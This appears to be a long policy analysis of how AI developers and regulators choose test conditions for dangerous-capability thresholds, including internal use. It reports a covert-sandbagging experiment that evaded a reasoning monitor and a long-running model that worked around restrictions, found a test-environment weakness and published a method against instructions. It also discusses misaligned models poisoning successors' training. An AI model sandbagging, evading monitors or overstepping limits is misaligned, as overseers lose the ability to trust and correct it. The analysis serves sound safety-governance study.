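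The July revision narrowed this condition. Suppose AI progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools kept it at its old pace. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic says this would not meet the condition, because a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI researchers for a long time without reaching the threshold in this way.

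The threshold for misaligned systems also covers how a system is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and act deceptively. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors. A model with access to a training cluster could meet the threshold even if the same model would not meet it as a customer's chatbot. Anthropic accordingly titles the list "Capability or usage threshold".

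### Which internal models Anthropic must report on

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers all the models it has released by a certain date, no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers an internally deployed model if Anthropic has determined that both of these are true:

- The model could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated research.
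- Those risks significantly exceed the risks from models in an earlier report.

At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that a new internal model has significantly raised these risks between reports, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis of it.

These commitments are unusually specific for models that the public can't use, but they have two limits. The time limit for reporting starts when Anthropic makes the determination, so a slow assessment delays the report without breaking the rule. The criteria for internal models also leave out biological and chemical weapons, which Anthropic considers when it releases a model. An employee with an unrestricted model could in principle misuse it, but Anthropic is presumably more worried about the far larger number of outside users.

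The criteria also refer to models rather than configurations, so if staff give an old model a much better scaffold, it isn't clear that Anthropic must publish a new analysis within 30 days. The regular reports would probably cover the change if the model is publicly available, since they include every released model and must describe noteworthy changes in safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's framework

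Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, falls somewhere between these two. The company says it seeks to give a model suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that tests also reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. These systems could include Google's own, such as AlphaEvolve, but the framework doesn't specifically require testers to use them. The standard for the tests is how people are likely to use the model, rather than what the strongest attacker could do with it.

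Google DeepMind does address internal use in its discussion of safeguards. Maheshwari and colleagues quote its discussion of "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. Version 3.0 of its framework extended safety case reviews, in which the company has to argue that the risks are acceptable, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its advanced thresholds for AI research. Weak elicitation could prevent such a review by making a model appear to fall below the threshold.

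### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding about elicitation than the American laws. AI companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model or being fooled by sandbagging. The Code gives changes to inference compute, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning as examples. It also requires evaluators to have enough computing for long runs and repeated attempts, though it gives no figures. Signatories have to match two things as a minimum:

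- They must match the elicitation that relevant attackers could realistically achieve.
- They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolds and tools.

The requirement to match the expected context could apply to internal use because, as Maheshwari and colleagues point out, the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that signatories must assess. If a developer expects its own agents to do AI research with access to a training cluster, the natural reading is that the model should have equivalent tools when it is tested for that risk.

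That reading is plausible but not certain. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks from the development and use of the most capable general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify whether this includes purely internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues describe the EU rules as less clear on internal use than the American ones. The uncertainty is greatest for models that the developer never releases. Once a model is on the European market, the developer has a weaker case for ignoring its own heaviest use of that model.

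The Code also requires signatories to tell the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The office could compare this description with the reported test conditions and ask about any differences, but the public may not be able to make the same comparison.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Their provisions on internal use are substantially identical, and they mention it more explicitly than the EU's rules do. Maheshwari and colleagues identify three main duties:

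- A developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
- It must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- It must report on the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

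Developers also have to follow the plan they publish. But neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan's contents or specifies which scaffold, budget or tools a developer must use in its tests. A developer could apparently comply by planning to test its models for an hour in a basic scaffold, provided it described the plan accurately and carried it out.

It therefore matters which document counts as the plan. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the plan for California, which leaves its more detailed rules on refusals and scaffolds in a separate, largely voluntary document. A regulator might argue that the two documents belong together, because OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Either company could probably relax its voluntary testing rules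 without changing its legal obligations much.

Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a guide that would fill some of these gaps. They define internal use to include a publicly released model if the developer's own version has better capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. They think a developer should write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They also want reports to include AI research tests, measures of how much models contribute to real research, and the systems and permissions available to internal models.

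Another of the guide's indicators is how much more an internal model could help a malicious employee than public models could. This would be useful evidence about the difference between internal and release configurations. But details about insider threats could also help such an employee, so the guide recommends that developers report this indicator to regulators in confidence, which means outsiders would still not know how large the difference was.

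### Which changes require a new assessment?

Internal systems can change every week, but most of the rules rely on assessments at particular times. Kwon and Casper found that the rules do not specify which changes to an internal system require a developer to assess it again.

In a hypothetical case, a developer assesses a model in March and finds it below every threshold. In June, without changing the weights, staff connect it to a new scaffold, let it run for five days instead of one, and give it permission to launch training runs.

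Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would have to decide whether the new set-up was a significant internal agent that substantially advanced the capability frontier, or whether it made the old report inapplicable. Under its legal framework, OpenAI would ask whether the new integration materially increased the risk. Anthropic would have to include the model in its next Risk Report if the model was already public. It would also have to include an internal-only model if staff were using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or if the company had otherwise determined that the risks were significantly higher.

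In California, the developer would have to review its safeguards if the change amounted to a decision to use the model "extensively". The law doesn't specify whether switching from one-day to five-day runs would qualify. The developer might mention the new arrangement in its regular report on internal use, but it has considerable discretion over what to include. The EU Code's requirement that tests match the expected context would favour a new test with the new tools, if internal use counts.

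In each case the developer makes the first judgement about whether a word such as "significant", "substantial" or "extensive" applies. To judge that properly, it needs to know how much the new scaffold and longer runs improve the model. It can't find that out from the March test, so it may have to run much of the new assessment before it can decide whether the rules require one.

### The rules compared

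| Text and date | Which configuration must the developer test? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Highest system settings, almost no refusals and the best available scaffolds, to approximate an adversary. No set budget or run length. | Yes, for significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. Critical models need safeguards during development. |
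| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "State-of-the-art evaluations", with one-time results treated as a lower bound. No rules on settings, refusals or scaffolds. | In some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. |
| OpenAI, account of stage-by-stage review (November 2026) | Evaluations of the model and its safeguards at each stage, in light of its capabilities and access. | Yes. A model must pass a safety review before internal deployment. |
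| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | No safety mechanisms that hide capabilities, plus the scaffolds, fine-tuning and prompts of a realistic attacker. | Yes, through the AI research thresholds, but with test rules based on attackers. |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No general elicitation standard. The AI research threshold concerns the replacement of Anthropic's own researchers at up to about five times the cost, or faster AI progress. | Yes, for internal models with significantly higher misalignment or automated research risks, including any used for large-scale autonomous research. |
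| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Suitable scaffolds and other additions, to reflect the systems people are likely to build. | Yes, for large-scale internal deployment of models that reach advanced AI research thresholds. |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches both realistic attackers and the expected context of use. | Arguably. "Use" includes use by the developer, but the scope of the AI Act is unclear. |
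| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | None specified. The developer must follow its own published framework. | Yes. The developer must describe how it manages the risks and report on them regularly. |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | None specified, as in California. | Yes, in substantially the same terms as California. |

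## Under what conditions have developers judged their own recent models?

Developers already judge their most capable models under conditions that most customers never get. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI let the model work for 29 hours with up to 64 subagents to see if it could break into a web browser. That test was for a threshold Astra crossed. OpenAI used weaker conditions for AI research, where it concluded that Astra was below the threshold. In two of the tests behind that conclusion, the model had only one graphics processor.

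### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, describes tests in all three of the company's threshold areas. The table lists the conditions OpenAI gives in those descriptions.

| | Biology | Cyber (expert-led tests) | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Counted as correct answers in tests for the High level. Helpful-only version in most tests for the Critical level. | Not described. Some other cyber results came from a restricted access tier. | Not described |
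| Scaffold | Not described | Standard Codex harness with up to 64 subagents | Not described |
| Token budget | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Run length | Not given | 29 hours plus 12 for a browser, up to 12 for an operating system | Five hours in one test, otherwise not given |
| Tools | Code and specialised software in some tests | Web access, debuggers and disassemblers | One graphics processor in two tests, internet access in one of them |
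| Attempts | Not given | Not given, though some automated tests allowed four or five | Up to three scored submissions in one test |

OpenAI says it tried a variety of prompts and scaffolds. It again calls the results a lower bound, but doesn't estimate how much more capability a stronger configuration could reveal.

### Biology

For the High threshold, OpenAI tested Astra on four sets of questions about laboratory work. The version it tested still refused some of the questions, and OpenAI calculated a second score that counted every refusal as correct.

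| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The correction changed the outcome on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers things people usually learn only by doing the work. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, with another 16 refusals or evasive answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, corrects for refusals by excluding those questions. By that method the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the threshold.

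OpenAI calls the corrected score a conservative upper bound, but the correction accounts only for refusals. Astra's wrong answers still count as wrong, even if it would have got some of them right with a search tool or a second attempt. This hardly matters for the High threshold, since OpenAI treats Astra as having reached it.

Test conditions matter more for the Critical threshold, which OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached. In the four tests at this level, the model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments, and Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all of them. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version on three of the tests. It did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, so refusals probably weren't lowering Astra's scores. It is harder to tell whether more time or a better scaffold would have helped. The indicative thresholds are also preliminary,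 and OpenAI admits that they were difficult to set.

### Cyberattacks

In the expert-led cyber tests, Astra had to find unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends, which a security researcher working with an agent would normally do. This restriction fits the Critical threshold, which concerns attacks without human help, but Astra might get further with an expert's guidance.

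Astra broke into a build of the browser after 29 hours, so a tester who had stopped the run after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

OpenAI doesn't report what these runs cost or how many others failed. One of the two routes to the Critical threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, and knowing how often Astra failed would help in judging whether it meets that requirement.

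The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra separately, got weaker results on the hardest targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven challenges in the most difficult category. Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's environments also had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access. The system card doesn't give Irregular's run lengths or number of agents, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from the configuration. Irregular's results alone would have given OpenAI a weaker case for calling the model Critical.

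Anthropic also removes safeguards for cyber tests. R&D World reports that, with safeguards off, Anthropic's Mythos model produced a full working exploit for 70.8% of targets in Firefox, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 8.8%. Ordinary customers wouldn't get results like these from the safeguarded versions, so for cyberattacks both companies already test a stronger version than they usually release.

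### The decision on Astra before its release

OpenAI acted before it had the full set of results. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI reached this conclusion almost four weeks before the release.

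In response to this conclusion, OpenAI immediately restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began to monitor all its work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. It paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and many were still on hold eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model has to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before staff can use it widely as a coding agent.

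OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It reports that it held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. The pause overlapped with the Astra finding but did not result from it.

If OpenAI had waited until it was confident that Astra met the threshold, instead of acting when it couldn't rule that out, the stricter rules might not have applied until 1 September. Staff and agents could have used a model with Critical capability under weaker controls for more than three weeks. The case is good evidence that a developer can make a threshold decision early enough to affect internal use, but weaker evidence about the right test conditions, because OpenAI hasn't published the settings of the evaluations that prompted the August announcement.

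### OpenAI's tests of AI research

Astra didn't reach OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which depends on how much a model helps the company's own researchers. OpenAI used five tests to judge whether Astra had reached it.

The test closest to real internal work uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78%, better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. The score is direct evidence that Astra can do a useful part of a researcher's job on the company's own material. It doesn't show how much Astra would speed up research, since researchers also have to choose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

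Another test asks the model to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. The remaining three are more like public benchmarks:

- In NanoGPT, the model has one H100, a graphics processor used in data centres, and tries to speed up the training of a small language model.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it has one H100 and five hours to improve a small open model. The full version of the test allows ten hours.
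- In MLE-Bench Revised, it works on 72 machine-learning competition problems and can submit up to three solutions to see how they score.

OpenAI acknowledges that success on NanoGPT wouldn't show that a model can run training at the frontier. A modest score with one processor also doesn't show that the model would give only modest help to a researcher with a computing cluster, and this matters more for the threshold determination. None of these tests measures what Astra adds under the conditions in which OpenAI's researchers use it.

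The finding may still be right, since OpenAI's researchers often had to step in even when long agent tasks succeeded. But OpenAI had more reason to use a generous configuration here than in its cyber tests, because a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

### Did the model try?

Low scores are also misleading if a model underperforms on purpose. To check whether Astra could do this, OpenAI instructed it to score badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes.

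OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result isn't evidence that it held back in the real evaluations. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers are supposed to overcome sandbagging or allow for it, and the descriptions of the threshold tests include a correction for refusals but no similar one for sandbagging. Treating the low scores in biology and AI research as evidence of low capability therefore means assuming that Astra didn't hold back, which OpenAI's monitors can't fully check.

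### Anthropic's evidence from its own research

For AI research, Anthropic relies more directly on what happens inside the company. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, gives several reasons for placing the model below the threshold. The model's research abilities were at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic judged it far from able to replace research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. Anthropic made these judgements itself and says external testing was consistent with them.

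The actual pace of development reflects the conditions staff work under, but it measures AI's effect on the company's progress, not what one model can do. A shortage of computing power could keep the pace from doubling even if the model is very capable. The pace could also double for a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, and that doubling wouldn't count.

The measure also lags behind new models. When Anthropic published the card, staff could have had Opus 5.5 for only a limited time, so any sustained trend must have come mostly from earlier models. Anthropic therefore has to rely on tests and comparisons to predict the new model's effect. The choice of models matters too, because including unreleased models raises the estimated pace of Anthropic's progress, and the company's November declaration that the threshold was met depended on models still to come.

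Anthropic's other prominent figure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may introduce errors or a bias towards crediting Claude and would make the figure hard for an outsider to check.

Even if Claude does lead 26% of the work, that share isn't a direct measure of how much faster the work gets done. If the work Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work for output to double. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since people have to supervise it. The 26% is better evidence of how much work Anthropic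 trusts Claude with than of how capable Claude is, although a rise this steep would be surprising if Claude weren't getting better at the work.

Asking staff how much AI helps them also has problems. Anthropic relied on an employee survey to judge the AI research ability of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, because the model was close to the ceiling on most of the automated tests. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026 and found that the median worker thought AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Even if it were accurate, doubling the value of someone's work wouldn't necessarily double the pace of AI progress.

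### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR had examined an earlier version of Anthropic's case in May. The company's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

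METR had seen unpublished material from Anthropic, so it knew more than the report's ordinary readers. METR (2026) explains that it published both an original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The criticism remained in the updated review.

An informed outside reviewer found Anthropic's published reasoning about Opus 4.6 inadequate. The review doesn't establish that the model was dangerous or had crossed a threshold, since a poorly argued conclusion can still be true. But Anthropic has dropped its elicitation standard, so readers now depend on the quality of its published reasoning.

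### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic also often judges a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In May, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

In biology, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which it had judged to be below the threshold for novel weapons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses behind that judgment, so Anthropic placed it below the threshold too, although it treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons.

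If the older model really was below a threshold and the new one is no better, the new one is below it too. This comparison can be reliable even if the tests underestimate both models, as long as they underestimate them equally. But AISI's research found that newer models tend to gain more from large inference budgets on some tasks, so two models might perform similarly with a small budget and very differently with a large one.

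The method also carries any mistake in the original assessment into later ones. Anthropic had already found the biological case for Mythos 5 difficult. In June, it judged that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. If that judgement was too lenient, later models that seem similar will also be judged too leniently. The same could happen after a series of small improvements if Anthropic compared each model only with the one before it.

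Readers also need accurate test settings to check such comparisons. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one passage. Scores on some benchmarks keep rising well beyond one million tokens, so such an error could lead readers to misjudge how much a model might improve with more inference.

### OpenAI's long-running model

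Internal use sometimes exposes problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to it and monitored what it did.

When this model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. In some cases each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved. The pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured this behaviour, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of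 steps. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

These failures show that the model would do things OpenAI didn't want, and that short tests had given it too little opportunity to do them. Because they concern behaviour more than capability, they don't show that OpenAI had placed the model on the wrong side of a capability threshold.

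Some of the evidence does bear on capability, though. In one internal evaluation, the model took about an hour to find a weakness in its test environment, whereas earlier models gave up. It was working on a public version of the NanoGPT challenge and found a better way to adjust the learning rate towards the end of training. The model posted this method publicly, against its instructions, and six later record entries cited it. Persistence made the model less predictable and more useful for research, and a short test could have missed both effects. OpenAI says that evaluations are most useful when they last as long as the model's runs in actual use.

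### How quickly a result can become outdated

Even a well-designed test measures only the version of the model tested, and a later version may be more capable. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A version saved later in the model's development completed it in 6 of 10.

Each version made only ten attempts, so the difference has a standard error of about 21 percentage points, and a rise of 30 points could be due to chance. The rise matters less for a threshold based on whether a model can complete such an attack at all, because both versions did. It would matter more for a threshold that requires reliable success. Because the results come from different versions of the model, they illustrate a time gap rather than an elicitation gap.

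Developers release new models often enough to make this a regular problem. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were available by December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A three-month-old system card might therefore describe a model that the developer's staff no longer use for their hardest work.

### How far has practice moved from release conditions?

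Developers have made the most progress in accounting for refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic both test models without some or all of the safeguards that apply to customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two "configurations" of the same model.

OpenAI has also given outside testers more access than a customer would get. METR (2026) reports that, for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version without guardrails, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. This should make METR less likely to underestimate a model because of an unfamiliar scaffold. The result was still unclear because METR's measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

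For risks from misaligned models, assessments already focus on internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from several forms of misalignment is more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use. One limitation it lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

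There is less detail about Google DeepMind. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the company combines automated evaluations with red-teaming by specialists, who deliberately try to make a model behave badly, and that its Gemini documentation covers advanced capabilities separately from content safety. Kumari does not give the scaffold, budget or run length for these tests.

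Differences in reporting also make it hard to compare companies. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that developers often test different things and, even on the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings.

Current threshold tests usually use models that refuse less than the public release, and OpenAI's cyber tests also allowed long runs and many agents. The tests are weakest as a guide to internal use in AI research. OpenAI's tests leave out much of what its researchers have, while Anthropic's internal measures include those things but can't isolate what a new model adds. Neither company has published a comparison of the same model on the same research tasks with and without the internal tools and budgets, which an outsider would need to estimate the elicitation gap.

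## Should threshold decisions be made under internal conditions?

A developer that wants to know what its own agents and employees could do with a model should test it the way they use it. Internal conditions are a poorer guide to what could be done by outsiders, who don't have the company's private tools but may try things its staff have no reason to try, such as training a model specifically to design a pathogen.

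### The case for internal conditions

An AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals its developer never intended. Cars and toys mainly endanger the people who buy them, so companies test them before sale. METR wants developers to test AI models for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. Stix and colleagues also call for tests before internal use, especially for scheming, in which a model covertly works towards goals of its own.

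These arguments are about when to test. A developer could follow METR's advice by running its usual benchmarks in its usual scaffold a month earlier. Different test conditions are justified only if the set-up also changes the risk. Kwon and Casper argue that the same underlying model can pose quite different risks inside and outside the company because its permissions and connections to other systems differ. Maheshwari and colleagues add that public benchmarks may not measure how capable a model is in the codebase and infrastructure it can reach. If an agent sabotages a training run, it will use the permissions that staff gave it, so a test without those permissions can't show whether the sabotage would succeed.

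A weak test can also lead a developer to clear a model that has crossed a threshold. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models' risks for this reason. Testing under stronger conditions would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That limit also applies to tests run under internal conditions.

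Internal use may also be an early sign of what outsiders will soon be able to do. Goemans and colleagues point out that scaffolds cost little compared with training a model, and that a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex one around Claude Code in autumn 2025. Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by six months to a year. A capability that only a developer's staff can elicit today might therefore be available to many people a year or so later, through a model that nobody can withdraw.

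This supports preparing early more clearly than it supports declaring a threshold met today. It affects today's determination in one way, because a released model stays in use for months while outsiders' scaffolds improve, and the determination has to hold for that whole period. But an agent's success with the company's private code poorly predicts what anyone outside the company could do.

Kwon and Casper also argue that internal use is "upstream" of public use, because the models a company uses for research today help determine what it releases tomorrow. Maheshwari and colleagues describe how a misaligned model or a malicious employee could poison the next model's training data or corrupt the AI systems that grade that model, and how the damage could build up over several generations before anyone noticed. Stix and colleagues expect competition to make companies increasingly reluctant to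 release their best models, because automated research gives the leader a growing advantage. If they are right, some models will never be released, and a company that tests thoroughly only before release will never thoroughly test the models it relies on most.

### Objections and replies

Outside attackers may lack the developer's computing power and tools, and if so, a test that uses both will exaggerate what those attackers can do. Zhang quotes a rule from Microsoft's framework that testers should match their elicitation to the resources of the actors in the threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores a framework with this rule at 75% for elicitation and suggests that the company explain what resources it assumes attackers have.

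The objection holds for private tools but is much weaker for inference. Zhang describes a scale of attackers developed by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on which the second of five levels is one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. At the cap of roughly $80 per run in AISI's largest simulated network attacks, $10,000 would pay for about 125 runs. Magic, an AI developer, considers in its policy a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, enough for about 12,500 such runs. Attackers like these would never match an AI company's total computing, but they could easily spend more than a typical test costs.

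Internal configurations also change constantly, so a developer that tested each change would never finish. Kwon and Casper observe that staff can fine-tune a model on company data, connect it to other systems and split it into several variants without producing a stable version to test.

Maheshwari and colleagues would let developers focus on the highest-risk internal system and explain why their conclusions extend to similar ones. They wouldn't require a new assessment each time a developer adds a tool or edits a prompt, and would use a quarterly report to capture the combined effect of many small changes. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's Code of Practice lists extra tools and more inference compute among the changes that can require an updated report. Such rules leave developers to decide which changes count as small. Even so, a test of a strong configuration from last month is better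 evidence about internal use than a test of a configuration that staff never used.

Results from private set-ups are hard to compare or reproduce. Even small differences in resources or in the expertise of the people involved can greatly change a result, according to RAND research that Zhang cites. If each developer tests its model with its own scaffold and codebase, nobody will know whether a higher score reflects a better model. Developers can meet this objection by also running a standard test to compare models, while using the internal test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

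Maheshwari and colleagues ask developers to give regulators the prompts, scaffolds and scoring rules so that others can check the internal test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers sharing the deployment configuration and internal evaluation results with outside evaluators, who could then tell, for example, whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it was following standing instructions not to answer. Sharing this information takes staff time and creates security risks, so fewer people will be able to check an internal test than a public benchmark.

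Tests under internal conditions also cost more. In the invented example at the start, the test budget was $50 per task and the internal budget $2,000. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, the total would rise from $25,000 to $1 million. But the developer needs the expensive test only if the cheap one is inconclusive. A model that genuinely crosses the threshold in the cheap test needs no further testing, and one that can't manage even the easiest steps is unlikely to cross it with a larger budget. Maheshwari and colleagues would also let developers reuse recent results that remain valid. The supply of skilled staff may limit testing more than money does, since experts can take months to adapt a scaffold to a new problem.

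Testing under strong conditions might trigger safeguards too early. Kwon and Casper warn that badly drawn rules on internal use could burden legitimate research, and the sharp fall in computing for Astra-class models after OpenAI restricted them suggests how disruptive precautions can be. A developer can limit the disruption by choosing safeguards that match the test conditions. If a model crosses a threshold only with access to the company's code and training cluster, the sensible response is to restrict and monitor that access. The developer needn't delay a public release unless outsiders could assemble similar resources. This approach requires a framework that treats internal access and public release as separate decisions, which a framework with a single list of safeguards for each threshold doesn't do.

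The hardest objection to answer is that a developer has a reason not to look for a better scaffold if finding one would bring its model closer to a threshold that triggers costly safeguards.

Requiring tests under internal conditions is less vulnerable to developers choosing not to look for stronger set-ups than a general duty to find the best elicitation. Staff build better scaffolds to get more work done, so a company that stopped looking for them would slow its own research. Its logs would also record which scaffolds staff used, so the company would find it hard to claim afterwards that nobody knew of a stronger set-up. This argument fails in biology, because few employees need to find out the most a model can do there for their own work. The developer would need a separate obligation to try, preferably with outside evaluators who gain nothing from a low score.

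### Should test conditions follow the threat model?

Goemans and colleagues think the limit of a model's capability is becoming too hard to find, and that developers are increasingly asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. OpenAI's framework takes a similar approach to attackers. On this view, whether internal conditions are the right ones depends on whether the person or system that might cause harm is inside the company.

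The developer needs a separate estimate of the model's capability for each actor it is worried about, and the model has reached the threshold if any of these estimates is high enough. The relevant configurations include the developer's private tools when the actor is one of the developer's own agents, but not when it is an outside attacker.

This rule is the most defensible because it provides a reason for every choice of budget, scaffold and tool. It also avoids the objection that internal conditions exaggerate outside threats, since testers don't have to use those conditions to assess outside threats.

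However, the rule works only if the actor is clearly described, and many descriptions are vague. Zhang examined the published frameworks of twelve developers and found that some specify an attacker's education, budget and timetable, while others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. Four of the twelve describe no particular attacker for either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

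The missing details can determine the outcome. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred would better represent how many an attacker could make. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, and the attacker can recognise success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with five attempts and 87% with a hundred. A developer that hasn't specified how many attempts the attacker can make can therefore defend either estimate.

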